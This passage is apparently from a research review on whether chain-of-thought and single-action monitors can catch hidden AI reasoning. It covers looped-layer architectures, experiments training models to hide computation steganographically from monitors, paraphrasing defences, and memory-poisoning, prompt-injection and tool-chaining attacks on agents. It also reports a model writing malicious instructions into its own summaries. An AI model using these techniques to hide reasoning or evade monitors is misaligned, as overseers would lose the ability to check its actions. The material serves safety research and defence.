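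HybridThinker preserves the layer limit. Its memory tokens pass through the layers in the usual way, so the model still needs text to get a result back to layer 1. The method changes how the model remembers distant steps, but doesn't let it reason for longer without writing text.

### How looping layers can remove the limit

A *recurrent-depth* model, or looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers at the start, four in a loop and two at the end. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Huginn solved none of the GSM8K problems with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the test matched answers.

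According to a table in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), Coconut adds positions but keeps the depth of each one fixed, while looping adds depth without adding positions.

A fixed number of loops would still limit hidden reasoning if every loop had its own place in the cache. Each loop of a new token would read only what earlier tokens stored at the same loop. Information could then never pass from a later loop to an earlier one, so no chain could be longer than one token's loops allow.

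But according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), the cache grows in proportion to the number of loops when each loop's entries are stored separately, which makes many such models impractical on devices with little memory. Geiping and colleagues saved memory by sharing slots between loops. With k slots, loop i reads and writes slot i mod k, so later loops overwrite the entries of earlier ones.

Suppose a model has ten loops and five slots, and writes one token after another:

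1. For token 1, loop 1 writes to the first slot, and loop 6 later overwrites it.
2. For token 2, loop 1 reads the first slot and finds what token 1 computed at loop 6.
3. Token 2 builds on this result for five more loops, and its own loop 6 then stores the new result in the first slot.
4. For token 3, loop 1 picks up that result, and the process continues.

Each new token can add five loops to the chain, so after n tokens the longest chain is 10 + 5(n − 1) loops. For 1,000 tokens that is 5,005 loops, compared with ten if every loop had its own slot. None of this computation has to pass through the text, so the 1,000 tokens could be an ordinary meeting summary.

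Huginn can also do the same thing more directly, by starting each token's loop from the last state of the previous token instead of from a random state. In both cases, opaque serial depth grows with the length of the output. These designs carry information from later layers back to earlier ones without writing it as tokens, while the main argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* assumes that only written tokens can do this.

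A model won't necessarily use this. Geiping and colleagues added both options after training, so Huginn could not have learned long calculations that rely on them. It scored 5.86 on a conversation benchmark with four shared slots, against 5.63 in the standard setup, which shows only that sharing did no obvious harm. A model trained with shared slots might produce a very different result.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

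In September 2026, this became a dispute about a leading commercial model, GPT-6 Astra, after The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in it. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, wrote that the technique applied to a portion of the model. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details later. Six days after Kahn's article, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture rumors".

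Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face. Several experts in Kahn's article were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

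Pachocki's main reassurance was that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Critics answered that this depends on which depth he meant. If he meant the depth for one token, a model with shared slots could satisfy his statement and still build up an unlimited hidden chain over a long answer. His statement would rule out such a chain if he meant the longest chain over a whole answer.

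One critic built a benchmark, LatentMathBench, to look for signs of long hidden calculations. Each problem is a random sequence of arithmetic steps on a few variables, such as "b = b − d" followed by "d = a + 1", and the model must give one variable's final value without writing out any working. A model's score is the number of steps at which it answers correctly half the time. Astra's score was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4.

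The benchmark's developer then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long, simple calculation without doing all the steps. Multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others, so a model can guess well from statistical patterns. Two new versions of the benchmark avoided this. One used only swaps between variables, and the other used only addition, subtraction and bitwise XOR. Every model scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

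That lead is striking, and other tests found similar results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as puzzles and looking up one item after another. AISI's estimate for mathematics is also far above the earlier trend. But these results don't establish Astra's architecture, and LatentMathBench's developer doesn't treat the scores as proof.

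A long calculation also doesn't always need a deep network. Two swaps in a row equal one rearrangement of the variables, so a model can combine 64 swaps in pairs over six levels, just as it could add 64 numbers. Astra may have learned more such shortcuts than earlier models.

LatentMathBench is also poorly suited to detecting shared slots. The whole calculation is in the prompt, and software normally processes a prompt's tokens in parallel. All the tokens run loop 1 together, so token 2 can't start with what token 1 computes at loop 6. The hidden chain grows only when the model processes tokens one after another, as it does when writing, and here it writes only a single number. Unless OpenAI processes prompts in an unusual way, Astra's lead must come mostly from something other than slot sharing. A better test would have the model write a long irrelevant text before answering, and check whether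 it could do longer calculations after longer text.

OpenAI doesn't deny that Astra is harder to monitor, but it disagrees with critics about the cause. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". He told critics that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. This is consistent with his team's finding that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text.

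Pachocki's statement about depth didn't disclose:

- how many of Astra's layers loop, if any do, and how many times
- whether different loops or layers share places in the cache
- whether the factor of two refers to one token or to a whole answer
- how OpenAI counts depth, and what GPT-4's depth is

Sheffield and colleagues have proposed that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning and communication their architectures allow. For Astra, the most useful figures would be its opaque serial depth after one written token and after 10,000. If the second figure is only slightly larger than the first, the model still has to write down any long chain of reasoning.

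## Can models hide information in one step and use it in a later one?

A model that reasons in ordinary text has to write down any long calculation, but the text might not look like that calculation. For example, an answer about train speeds could in principle also contain a running count of something else, recorded in small choices that look accidental to a reader.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, separate three behaviours that researchers often run together:

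- **Steganographic messaging** hides information the model already has inside innocent-looking text.
- **Encoded reasoning** works through a problem in a format people can't read, without trying to look innocent.
- **Steganographic reasoning** works through one problem inside text that appears to be about something else.

Secret messages are mainly useful for reaching another reader, such as a second agent or a fresh session that has only the text. A model rarely needs to send itself one within one task, because its KV cache still covers what it read earlier. Steganographic reasoning is more worrying when monitoring a single model, because it would let the model carry out long calculations in its text without anyone noticing.

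To keep a hidden running total while answering a question about trains, a model has to go through a loop:

1. It reads the last hidden total back from its own text.
2. It adds the next number.
3. It picks the concealed form of the new total.
4. It writes the next part of the answer so that the words make sense and also carry the total.

Messaging needs only the last two operations, while encoded reasoning needs the first three but no cover story. Hidden text extends a model's reasoning only if the model reads it back and uses it in further computation. If the model skips the first operation and works out every total silently from the prompt, its hidden totals are just messaging, and the layer limit still applies.

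### How Schulz and colleagues tested for it

Schulz and colleagues gave models two tasks at once. The *main task* was an ordinary request. The *side task* was a hidden calculation that produced a new value at each step, and the model had to record those values in its answer to the main task. It then gave the final value on a separate line, which the researchers removed before a monitor read the answer. They switched off the chain of thought and studied the visible answer because models have little control over their chains of thought, so a failure there might have come from that lack of control rather than from an inability to reason covertly.

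One side task was to keep a running total, recording only the remainder after division by 2 or 3. A transformer can compute this in parallel without writing anything, so a correct total doesn't prove that it used the hidden text. The other was a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and the cups are then rearranged in a series of moves. If a standard conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can track the ball through an unlimited number of moves without writing anything.

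Most of the encoding schemes used formatting details that don't change a text's meaning, so they work with almost any answer. *Encoding accuracy* is the share of hidden values that someone who knows the scheme can recover. The researchers also measured how often the final value was right. They compared this with the same model's accuracy when it answered immediately with no working, which hidden reasoning must beat to count as reasoning, and when it used an ordinary chain of thought.

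The monitor, GPT-5-mini, read the whole text but had no description of the formatting scheme. It scored each answer from 1 to 10 for material that seemed unrelated to the main task, and an answer that scored 3 or less counted as covert. In a validation test, at least 94% of ordinary answers scored 3 or less, compared with at most 4% of answers with openly inserted values, or 15% for the subtlest kind. Schulz and colleagues point out that a monitor with a description of the schemes could decode them directly, so a low score only means that the text looks normal to a reader without one.

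### The first few values are right and the rest are guesses

The first method was to prompt eight frontier models with a description of the scheme and two worked examples, then have them hide ten values in answers to real users' questions. When the prompt supplied the values, several models hid them accurately and covertly. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, reached 87% encoding accuracy with an average suspicion score of 1.2.

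When the models had to compute the values themselves, they encoded the first few correctly and the rest at chance. They probably worked out the first few silently and wrote them down, but never read them back to get the next one. On the shell game, no model's covert answers beat its baseline with no written working. Even with openly encoded reasoning, only GPT-5.5 beat that baseline.

The second method was reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with five hidden values that were each 0 or 1. Apart from a small bonus for a well-formed answer, the reward was

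reward = a · (1 − 0.1(s − 1)),

where a is encoding accuracy and s is the suspicion score, so every extra point of suspicion cost a tenth of the maximum. The model learned messaging within about a hundred training steps. It learned encoded reasoning, which had no monitor to satisfy, almost immediately. Steganographic reasoning stalled at 69% after 760 steps, with chance at 50%. That is about what a model would score by getting two values right and guessing three ((1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 70%), and the model was indeed close to chance from the third value on. Letting it invent its own scheme didn't help: with ten values, it reached 99% for messaging but stayed between 54% and 59% for reasoning.

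Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model first produces by chance. The third method, supervised fine-tuning, avoids this limit by training on answers that contain the correct hidden values. The table shows the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% encoding accuracy.

| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: reasoning |
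|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not in 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not in 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not in 21,000 | 1,900 | Not in 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not in 2,000 | – | – |

Steganographic reasoning worked in six of the eleven cases and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps. Two of the five failures are less informative than the others, because the researchers stopped Inkling's run and Qwen's shell-game run at only twice the steps that messaging had needed.

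Qwen learned the running total abruptly. For the first 4,300 training steps, it didn't get a single sequence of nine values completely right, and it got fewer than 10% of sequences right until about step 9,500. It then passed 90% within roughly 900 more steps. A developer who tested only for complete hidden calculations would have had very little warning.

Schulz and colleagues suspect that the models struggle to do everything in the same pass through the layers, since they handle each part of the loop well enough when they have fewer other things to do. They didn't design their experiments to test this explanation.

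Schulz and colleagues also revisited a positive result from Zolkowski and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4.5 tracked a hidden direction slightly better when told to encode it in its text (about 75.6% against 72.1%). GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues tested seven models of similar ability, and two improved. Much of the gain came from the encoding instructions, which explained the hidden task more fully than the baseline prompt did. When the baseline prompt included the same explanation, the two models still gained 3.7 and 5.3 percentage points, but their text contained no usable record of the direction. The instruction to go sentence by sentence may instead have helped them work through the moves in order.

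### An easier cover task

The results changed when the main task left the model many arbitrary choices. In the *knapsack problem*, the goal is to choose the items with the highest total value that fit within a weight limit. The prompt told the model to try a series of random packings and report the best. Nobody expects a reason for any particular packing, so the model could hide a piece of information in part of each one without making the answer worse.

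GPT-5.5 could hide information in one step and use it in a later one with prompting alone. It encoded all 24 hidden values correctly and gave the right final value 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered without working through the problem (chance is 50%). The other eight models drifted to chance. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's encoding accuracy on nine hidden values rose from chance to 100% within about 20 training steps.

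That run rewarded each hidden value separately, which real training would be unlikely to do, so Schulz and colleagues repeated it with a reward for the final value only. The same model stayed near chance for all 40 steps, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. Its encoding accuracy also rose to 100%, even though the intermediate values earned no reward, because encoding them helped it get the final answer.

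The prompt had described the scheme, so the larger model didn't have to invent one. It also wasn't very covert, since its suspicion score averaged 5.2 and was still about 4 at the end, above the threshold of 3. A score of 5.2 reduced the reward for a correct answer by only about 23%. The score was falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have produced a better disguise.

Models also make arbitrary choices in more common tasks than knapsack problems. Schulz and colleagues mention variable names in code, and a programming agent picks hundreds of those. A monitor that reads one tool call at a time has no basis for flagging a variable name, and one that reads every call would still have to identify which names carried hidden information.

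### Testing whether a model uses its hidden values

Correct hidden values don't show that the model needed them, because it might have computed each one internally and written it down without using what it wrote. To test this, Schulz and colleagues changed one value in a model's answer and let the model continue from there.

Suppose the hidden inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the model keeps a running total modulo 2. The correct totals are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The researchers change the third total from 0 to 1. A model that reads its text back will carry the error forward and continue with 0 and 0, but one that recomputes from the prompt will still continue with 1 and 1.

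In the two successful knapsack runs, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error. In fine-tuned Qwen, fewer than 20% of later values followed an error in one of the first three values, 45% followed an error in the fourth, and 80% to 95% followed an error in the fifth or later. Qwen could evidently recompute a total silently over three or four inputs, and beyond that it relied on its own text. This limit matches the point at which models failed in the prompting and reinforcement learning experiments.

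Other fine-tuned models gave less clear results. Nemotron-3-Super returned to the true totals more often than it followed the error (43% against 28%), and in several models many later values matched neither pattern. The models were also never trained to handle a wrong value in their own text. Schulz and colleagues say there is good but not conclusive evidence that successful models reasoned through the hidden text.

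The experiments estimate what models can learn when someone deliberately teaches them, using an easy side task and a ready-made scheme. Failure under those conditions is reassuring about ordinary training. But the experiments used only prompting, the weakest of the three methods, on frontier models, and they didn't include GPT-6 Astra. A model that can track 30 values without writing them down doesn't need a hidden scratchpad to track ten. Better unwritten reasoning would therefore make steganographic reasoning less necessary for short problems and this kind of test harder to interpret.

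### Does replacing banned words count as steganography?

Training can push models towards encoded reasoning without anyone intending it. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on three tasks and penalised certain words in the chain of thought. A developer might do something similar to stop a model from writing about cheating.

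The models replaced the penalized words with synonyms, abbreviations or look-alike characters and solved the tasks in the same way as before. When the penalty covered a class of words, such as names, they also replaced names that hadn't come up in training. The disguised reasoning also affected their answers.

Skaf and colleagues call this steganographic because the model keeps using its method while a filter for the banned words finds nothing. Schulz and colleagues classify it as encoded reasoning. The text isn't disguised as being about something else, and a reader can usually tell that the model is tracking coins under odd names.

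Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, would side with Skaf and colleagues, because they define hidden content by who can use it. They compare the model under suspicion, the *receiver*, with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, the *sentinel*. Let I_rec be the receiver's gain in accuracy from reading the reasoning, and I_sen the sentinel's gain. The *normalised steganographic gap* is

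1 − I_sen / I_rec.

The gap is 0 if the reasoning helps both models equally, and 1 if it helps only the receiver. One model was trained to track coin flips with a set of code words. Reading its own reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points, while the same text helped a model trained without code words by only about 4 points, for a gap of 0.92. A model that knew half of the code words gained 37 points, for a gap of 0.29.

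The same text can be steganographic for one monitor and readable for another. With more time to reason, the sentinel decoded the code words more often and the gap shrank. Simple substitutions will completely evade a word filter but work much less well against a capable language model. I think the stricter definition is better for judging how close models are to reasoning unnoticed, and the gap for measuring what a particular monitor misses.

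The gap registers hidden information only if that information changes what the receiver does during the test. A model that stores a secret at step 3 for use at step 40 would therefore pass a test that ends at step 20.

### A message in the pattern of reasoning moves

In *Conceptual Steganography* (2026), Zhou and May hid messages in the kind of reasoning each step contains, rather than in its wording. They divided a chain of thought into steps and picked one reasoning move, such as pointing out how the current approach could fail. Each step stands for 1 if it contains the move and 0 if it doesn't. A model rewrote its finished reasoning to carry a random string of bits, and a receiver who knew the chosen move read them back.

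Each chain of thought carried about four to six bits. The rewriting barely changed the models' answers to the questions, which came from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH-500 (mathematics). Because the bits were given in advance and the model didn't compute with them, this is messaging and not steganographic reasoning.

Such a signal is hard to see in any one step because careful reasoners normally warn of possible failures in some steps and not in others. Suppose that 20% of steps contain a warning in ordinary reasoning, and 50% do when the warnings encode a random message. A step with a warning is then only 2.5 times as likely under a hidden message as without one, far too little to justify an alarm. A step without a warning is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times as likely. In a record of 20 steps, ten with a warning and ten without, the combined ratio is (2.5 × 0.625)¹⁰, or about 87 to 1 in favor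 of a hidden message.

A monitor that adds up evidence over many steps could therefore detect what a single-step monitor can't. It would have to count the right move, and a sender could evade this test by sending fewer bits and keeping the move at its usual frequency. If the sender also split its secret as in the two-share example, even a monitor with the code couldn't recover any of the secret from one step. The moves might still look out of place, since the sender inserts them whether or not a step calls for them. Zhou and May didn't test whether anyone can detect the messages.

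### Paraphrasing as a defence

The standard defence is to have a second model, a *paraphraser*, reword the text before the receiver reads it. The paraphraser tries to keep the meaning and change everything else, so a message that depends on word choice or formatting should disappear. If a model might use text it has hidden for itself, the paraphraser has to reword each step before the model writes the next. The software also has to rebuild the KV cache from the new wording, or the model will continue to attend to the original.

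Zhou and May tried two paraphrasers on their messages. One only reworded each step. The other was also told which reasoning move carried the message and instructed to remove it. The table shows how often the receiver still recovered the whole message. Without paraphrasing, the rate was at least 95% for the three models they checked.

| Model | GPQA, ordinary paraphrase | GPQA, targeted paraphrase | MATH-500, ordinary paraphrase |
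|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% | Not tested | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 92% | 20% | 30% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89% | 20% | 66% |

Ordinary paraphrasing removed little of the hidden information on GPQA but a good deal on MATH-500. The messages still survived more often than keyword-based ones, which survived 76% to 90% of the time on GPQA and 12% to 78% on MATH-500. The choice of paraphraser made a large difference. When MiMo-V2.5-Pro reworded the other models' mathematics, recovery rose by 29 percentage points for Qwen and fell by 38 for DeepSeek. Zhou and May tried four moves, and these figures are for the most robust one. With MiMo on GPQA, messages based on two of the other moves survived ordinary paraphrasing only 33% and 16% of the time.

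Targeted paraphrasing left the receiver with 27% to 37% of the bits wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors were random and independent, each step could still carry about 0.05 to 0.16 bits. A sender could get a message through by repeating it, but would need roughly 6 to 22 steps for each reliable bit. In a long task, that would do little to prevent the sender from passing on a short secret, such as a yes or no.

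Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues found the same pattern with a wider range of codes. They trained models to hide an applicant's nationality in a summary of a loan application, using two codes based on formatting, two on wording or grammar, and two on content. Before paraphrasing, the receiver made the correct loan decision every time, compared with about 70% of the time from the financial details alone. A mild paraphraser fully disrupted only one of the six codes. A more aggressive one lowered accuracy to between 38% and 74% for the four codes based on formatting, wording or grammar, but accuracy was still 95% and 100% for the two based on content, because a paraphraser that preserves the content also preserves those codes.

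The aggressive paraphraser also damaged about 16% of the summaries. In one, an applicant's expenses changed from $18,742 a year to $18,742 a month. If a model does worse after this kind of rewording, nobody can tell whether it lost a hidden code or just some facts.

This complicates a test that Anthropic has used to look for encoded reasoning. The company trains one copy of a base model on a reasoning model's original chains of thought and another copy on paraphrases of them. If the copies do equally well, the exact wording probably didn't matter, but the same result would occur if a code survived the paraphrasing or if neither copy learned to read the code.

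A developer could go further and reword a model's reasoning throughout normal use. If the model's performance and behaviour don't get worse, it probably doesn't depend on unreadable reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a strong paraphraser could even replace arbitrary details, such as an unexplained 20-digit number, with different random ones. They note that rewording can moderately reduce performance if the model hasn't trained with it, and that even very strong paraphrasing can't rule out steganographic reasoning.

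Training with the paraphraser in place would reduce the performance loss, but the model could also learn codes that get past it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) cites work by Mathew and colleagues showing that two models trained against a paraphraser can still learn to exchange hidden messages. Schulz suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one, in the hope that a code that gets past the first won't get past the second.

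## What do checks on single actions miss when agents keep files and memory?

An agent that can save files can pass information to a later step in an ordinary note, without a hidden code. A check on a single later action misses the note and whatever led the agent to write it.

Suppose the server agent reads on Monday that host delta keeps no audit log, and saves the line "run maintenance scripts on delta" to its memory file. Three weeks later, in a new session, it reads the note and runs a script on delta. A single-step monitor reads only the command, which looks ordinary. A prefix monitor that starts over with each session also reads the note, but the note doesn't explain why the agent chose delta. The likely reason, that delta keeps no audit log, is in the record of Monday's session, which neither monitor reads.

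This is a different problem from unwritten computation. The configuration line, the note and the command are all text, so an investigator who put them side by side could see the connection without decoding any hidden states. The monitor misses it because nobody gives it both ends of the chain. (The agent's motive for writing the note may still be unwritten.)

### Where agents keep information

| Store | What reaches the later action | What a monitor of that action may lack |
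|---|---|---|
| Context window | Earlier text, or a summary of it once the window fills up | The text that the summary replaced |
| Memory file | Notes from earlier sessions | The session in which the agent wrote the note |
| Database | Stored facts that match the current request | The document or conversation behind each fact |
| Shared folder | Files left by anyone with access | Who wrote a file, and why |
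| Other agents' notes | Requests, results and plans | The other agents' trajectories |

The context window belongs in the table because software shortens it during long tasks, which is called *compaction*. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that every long session goes through compaction, even if the agent has no memory feature. Memory software selects what to store, so developers can add a check at that step. A summariser has to process the whole window, and it loses track of where each statement came from as it condenses the text.

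### How a stored fact loses its source

Many agents save short facts that a language model writes from the raw records, rather than the records themselves, and retrieve the relevant facts later. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this rewriting can remove both wording that would have exposed a planted instruction and any sign that the information came from an untrusted source. According to a comparison of memory products in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing system, Mem0 loses a fact's source when it updates the fact, Memobase deletes sources, and Supermemory keeps the original passage.

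Rewriting messages for storage can also make a claim sound more certain. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Both stored the promotion as a plain fact every time, while a store that kept messages word for word never did. An agent handling access requests then gave Alice full administrator access, although she was only entitled to view files.

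Kwon also put different versions of the claim directly into the prompts of five models. Losing the hedge mattered more than losing the source. A flat statement that Alice was an administrator usually led to a wrongful grant, even when the prompt attributed it to a user. Hedging the claim with "Rumor has it" stopped the wrongful grants in four of the five models.

This can also happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session the agent never saw. The agent wrongly granted 69% of her requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction was in the same conversation, both products updated the fact and the agent wrongly granted none. These tests are small and hand-built, with 16 requests per condition, but they show why adding the memory entry to a monitor's input may not help. The grant looks correct because the entry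 still lists Alice as an administrator.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which memory software recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even without an attack. It also cites an OpenAI report that a model in training wrote malicious instructions into its own summaries.

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured how often false memory entries cause harm later. Six current models each worked through 60 sessions as an office assistant. Outside documents contained 150 planted items per model, such as a false payout account, and a request that depended on the same detail came 1 to 40 sessions later. Without any defence, entries were saved without their source, and the software regularly merged entries on the same topic and kept the newest value. Planted items led to a wrong action 2% of the time with Claude Haiku 5.5, 43% with Claude Sonnet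 5.5 and 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. For the other three models, the rate was between 23% and 41%.

Most of this variation arose when the models read the documents and chose what to save. Llama saved something from every planted document. The other five models together saved something from 12% of those that gave blunt orders, but 53% of those that stated the false detail plainly. Judging each document separately works much better when the document reads like an attack. It can also reject genuine information, since real suppliers send new bank details by email too. GPT-6 Luna, one of the cautious models, saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts it came across. A keyword filter on what the models saved made no difference.

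### When the original text is gone

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, tested whether such an instruction can change a decision in a later session that no longer contains it:

1. In the first session, the agent does an ordinary task and comes across the planted instruction. The researchers check whether it has saved the instruction as a rule.
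2. If it has, they remove the planted text and start a new session, keeping the agent's memory.
3. The agent gets a legitimate task that mentions neither the rule nor the attacker's preferred outcome.
4. GPT-5 judges whether the agent followed the rule, whether it completed the task, and whether it behaved erratically, for example by looping or contradicting itself.

In one example, an imported note tells the agent to name Harbor Clearing as the recipient in future expense summaries, although the correct recipient is Northstar Travel. When the user later asks for a routine summary, the agent produces a complete one that names Harbor Clearing.

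In 192 of the benchmark's 288 cases, the instruction is planted in outside content. In the other 96, a collaborator with few privileges gives it directly. Wang and colleagues ran every case three times on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models from 2025. The table shows the results for outside content. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Agent system and model | Saved the rule | Followed it later, if saved | Saved and followed it |
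|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 92% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 83% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

Averaged over the four configurations, the agent followed the rule, completed the task and showed no erratic behaviour in 55.7% of the runs where it had saved the rule. A monitor that looked only for erratic behaviour would have passed all of these runs. The judge's instructions didn't count calmly obeying a harmful rule as erratic, so a better monitor might have flagged some of them. If the second session includes the original expense record, a monitor can compare it with the summary and find that the recipients differ. It would need the first session to find out whether the user had approved the change.

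The share of rules saved is probably higher than it would be in normal work, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and an agent that didn't save the rule got a second prompt. Claude Code also carried over more than its memory files, so some of the later influence may have come from elsewhere.

Unrelated work in between weakened the effect only somewhat. In a separate test with Claude Code, Wang and colleagues inserted up to four ordinary sessions between the two sessions. Among runs that had saved the rule at the start, the share that followed it fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini.

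They also tested a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, with instructions hidden in a picture on a shopping page. In the next session, the agent followed the attacker's preference in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% after a clean picture. The same model acted on only 2% of Motwani's planted items, but the tests used different agents, tasks and planted material, so neither figure is a good guide to how the model would do elsewhere. In six of the picture cases, the agent followed the preference even though the researchers hadn't found it in memory, so inspecting memory files wouldn't catch everything either.

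### Spreading a task over more turns

An attacker can also spread a harmful task over many turns of a single interaction. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 644 tests in which another AI system attacks the agent and revises its approach as the agent responds. In *task injection*, text planted in tool results leads the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through plausible intermediate actions. This attack's success rate against GPT-4o rose from zero with no attack turns to about 80% with five. Against Qwen-3, it levelled off at about 90% after three turns.

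A single planted message succeeded less often than the longer attack against most models. Its success rate was 62.5% against GPT-4o and 2.1% against GPT-5.1, compared with 79.9% and 21.5% for the longer attack. The gap was only two percentage points for Gemini-3, and both attacks failed every time against Claude 4.5. But extra turns also give the attacker more attempts and more feedback, so these figures don't isolate the effect of splitting up the task.

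The *tool chaining* attack most directly exploits checks on single actions. A malicious user breaks a harmful task into tool calls that each look harmless and requests them one after another. This succeeded 73.3% of the time even against Claude 4.5, compared with 27.2% for *intent hijacking*, in which the user gradually talks the agent into the harmful task.

Jiang and colleagues also tested existing defences, including two classifiers. Llama Guard checks for malicious user prompts, and a DeBERTa model checks for malicious instructions in tool results. The table shows attack success without and with the relevant classifier.

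| Model | Intent hijacking (Llama Guard) | Tool chaining (Llama Guard) | Task injection (DeBERTa) | Memory poisoning (DeBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% → 73.3% | 96.3% → 48.2% | 93.1% → 6.9% | 48.0% → 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% → 50.0% | 90.4% → 66.5% | 86.8% → 35.4% | 34.6% → 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 71.0% | 94.1% → 64.7% | 79.9% → 12.7% | 63.3% → 31.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% → 55.4% | 94.6% → 48.6% | 21.5% → 2.8% | 51.3% → 38.5% |
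| Gemini-3 | 46.2% → 46.4% | 95.9% → 49.0% | 43.1% → 13.8% | 67.3% → 55.1% |
| Claude 4.5 | 27.2% → 24.7% | 73.3% → 46.7% | 0% → 0% | 38.8% → 32.7% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences built for one-shot attacks don't reliably stop long ones. This holds overall, but the DeBERTa classifier stopped most task injection, apparently because the planted text still contained recognisable instructions. It did much worse against memory poisoning, where the attacker disguises planted text as a record of the user's preferences. Motwani's result for blunt and plain documents is similar.

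Llama Guard, a classifier of malicious prompts, cut the success of tool-chaining attacks by between a quarter and a half. This effect is more surprising, because the classifier should have done very little if every request had looked harmless. Many of the requests probably looked more suspicious than the attacker intended.

### Finding the step that went wrong

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) released 12,536 trajectories in which every step is labeled as benign, an injection point, hijacked, or a failed injection. An open model wrote the trajectories, which cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work.

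Attacks in this data enter through something the agent reads, most often a web page or an email, and do harm when the agent changes something, most often by running a command, forwarding a message or filling in a form. In the 900 *delayed executions*, the agent reads the planted text, continues with the user's task, takes a single hijacked step and then returns to the task. Reading an email and forwarding one are both everyday actions, so a monitor has to connect them to the user's request to detect the attack.

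Even the label on a step can depend on what the agent does later. A step where the agent reads planted text is labeled an injection point if the agent later acts on the text, and a failed injection if it refuses. Two identical reads can therefore have different labels, and a monitor that sees only one step can't tell them apart.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple classifier on surface features, including suspicious keywords, outside recipients and calls to tools that send or delete things. It caught 88.0% of attacks in which every step after the injection was hijacked. It caught only 23.1% of delayed executions and 8.2% of *partial hijacks*, in which the agent serves the attacker for one or two steps and then recovers. It also flagged 10.5% of ordinary trajectories.

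The classifier combined features from the whole record, so this wasn't a test of single-step monitoring. A single outside recipient counted no matter how many harmless steps surrounded it, so the classifier probably missed the shorter hijacks because they seldom had one. A monitor that understood the user's task might do much better.

Suspicious wording was a poor sign of an attack. Keywords such as "transfer" and "audit" appeared in 97.3% of the harmless trajectories written to resemble attacks, but in 71.0% of real attacks. A language model that screened the data rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless lookalikes, typically because their content seemed suspicious.

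The data has serious weaknesses as a test of monitors. The planted text almost always arrives at step 2 or 3, and no trajectory is longer than 11 steps, so the data can't test how well a monitor handles long gaps. In four of the five fields, a detector that looked up only the invented user's identity could tell attacks from other trajectories more than 93% of the time.

### Two real operations

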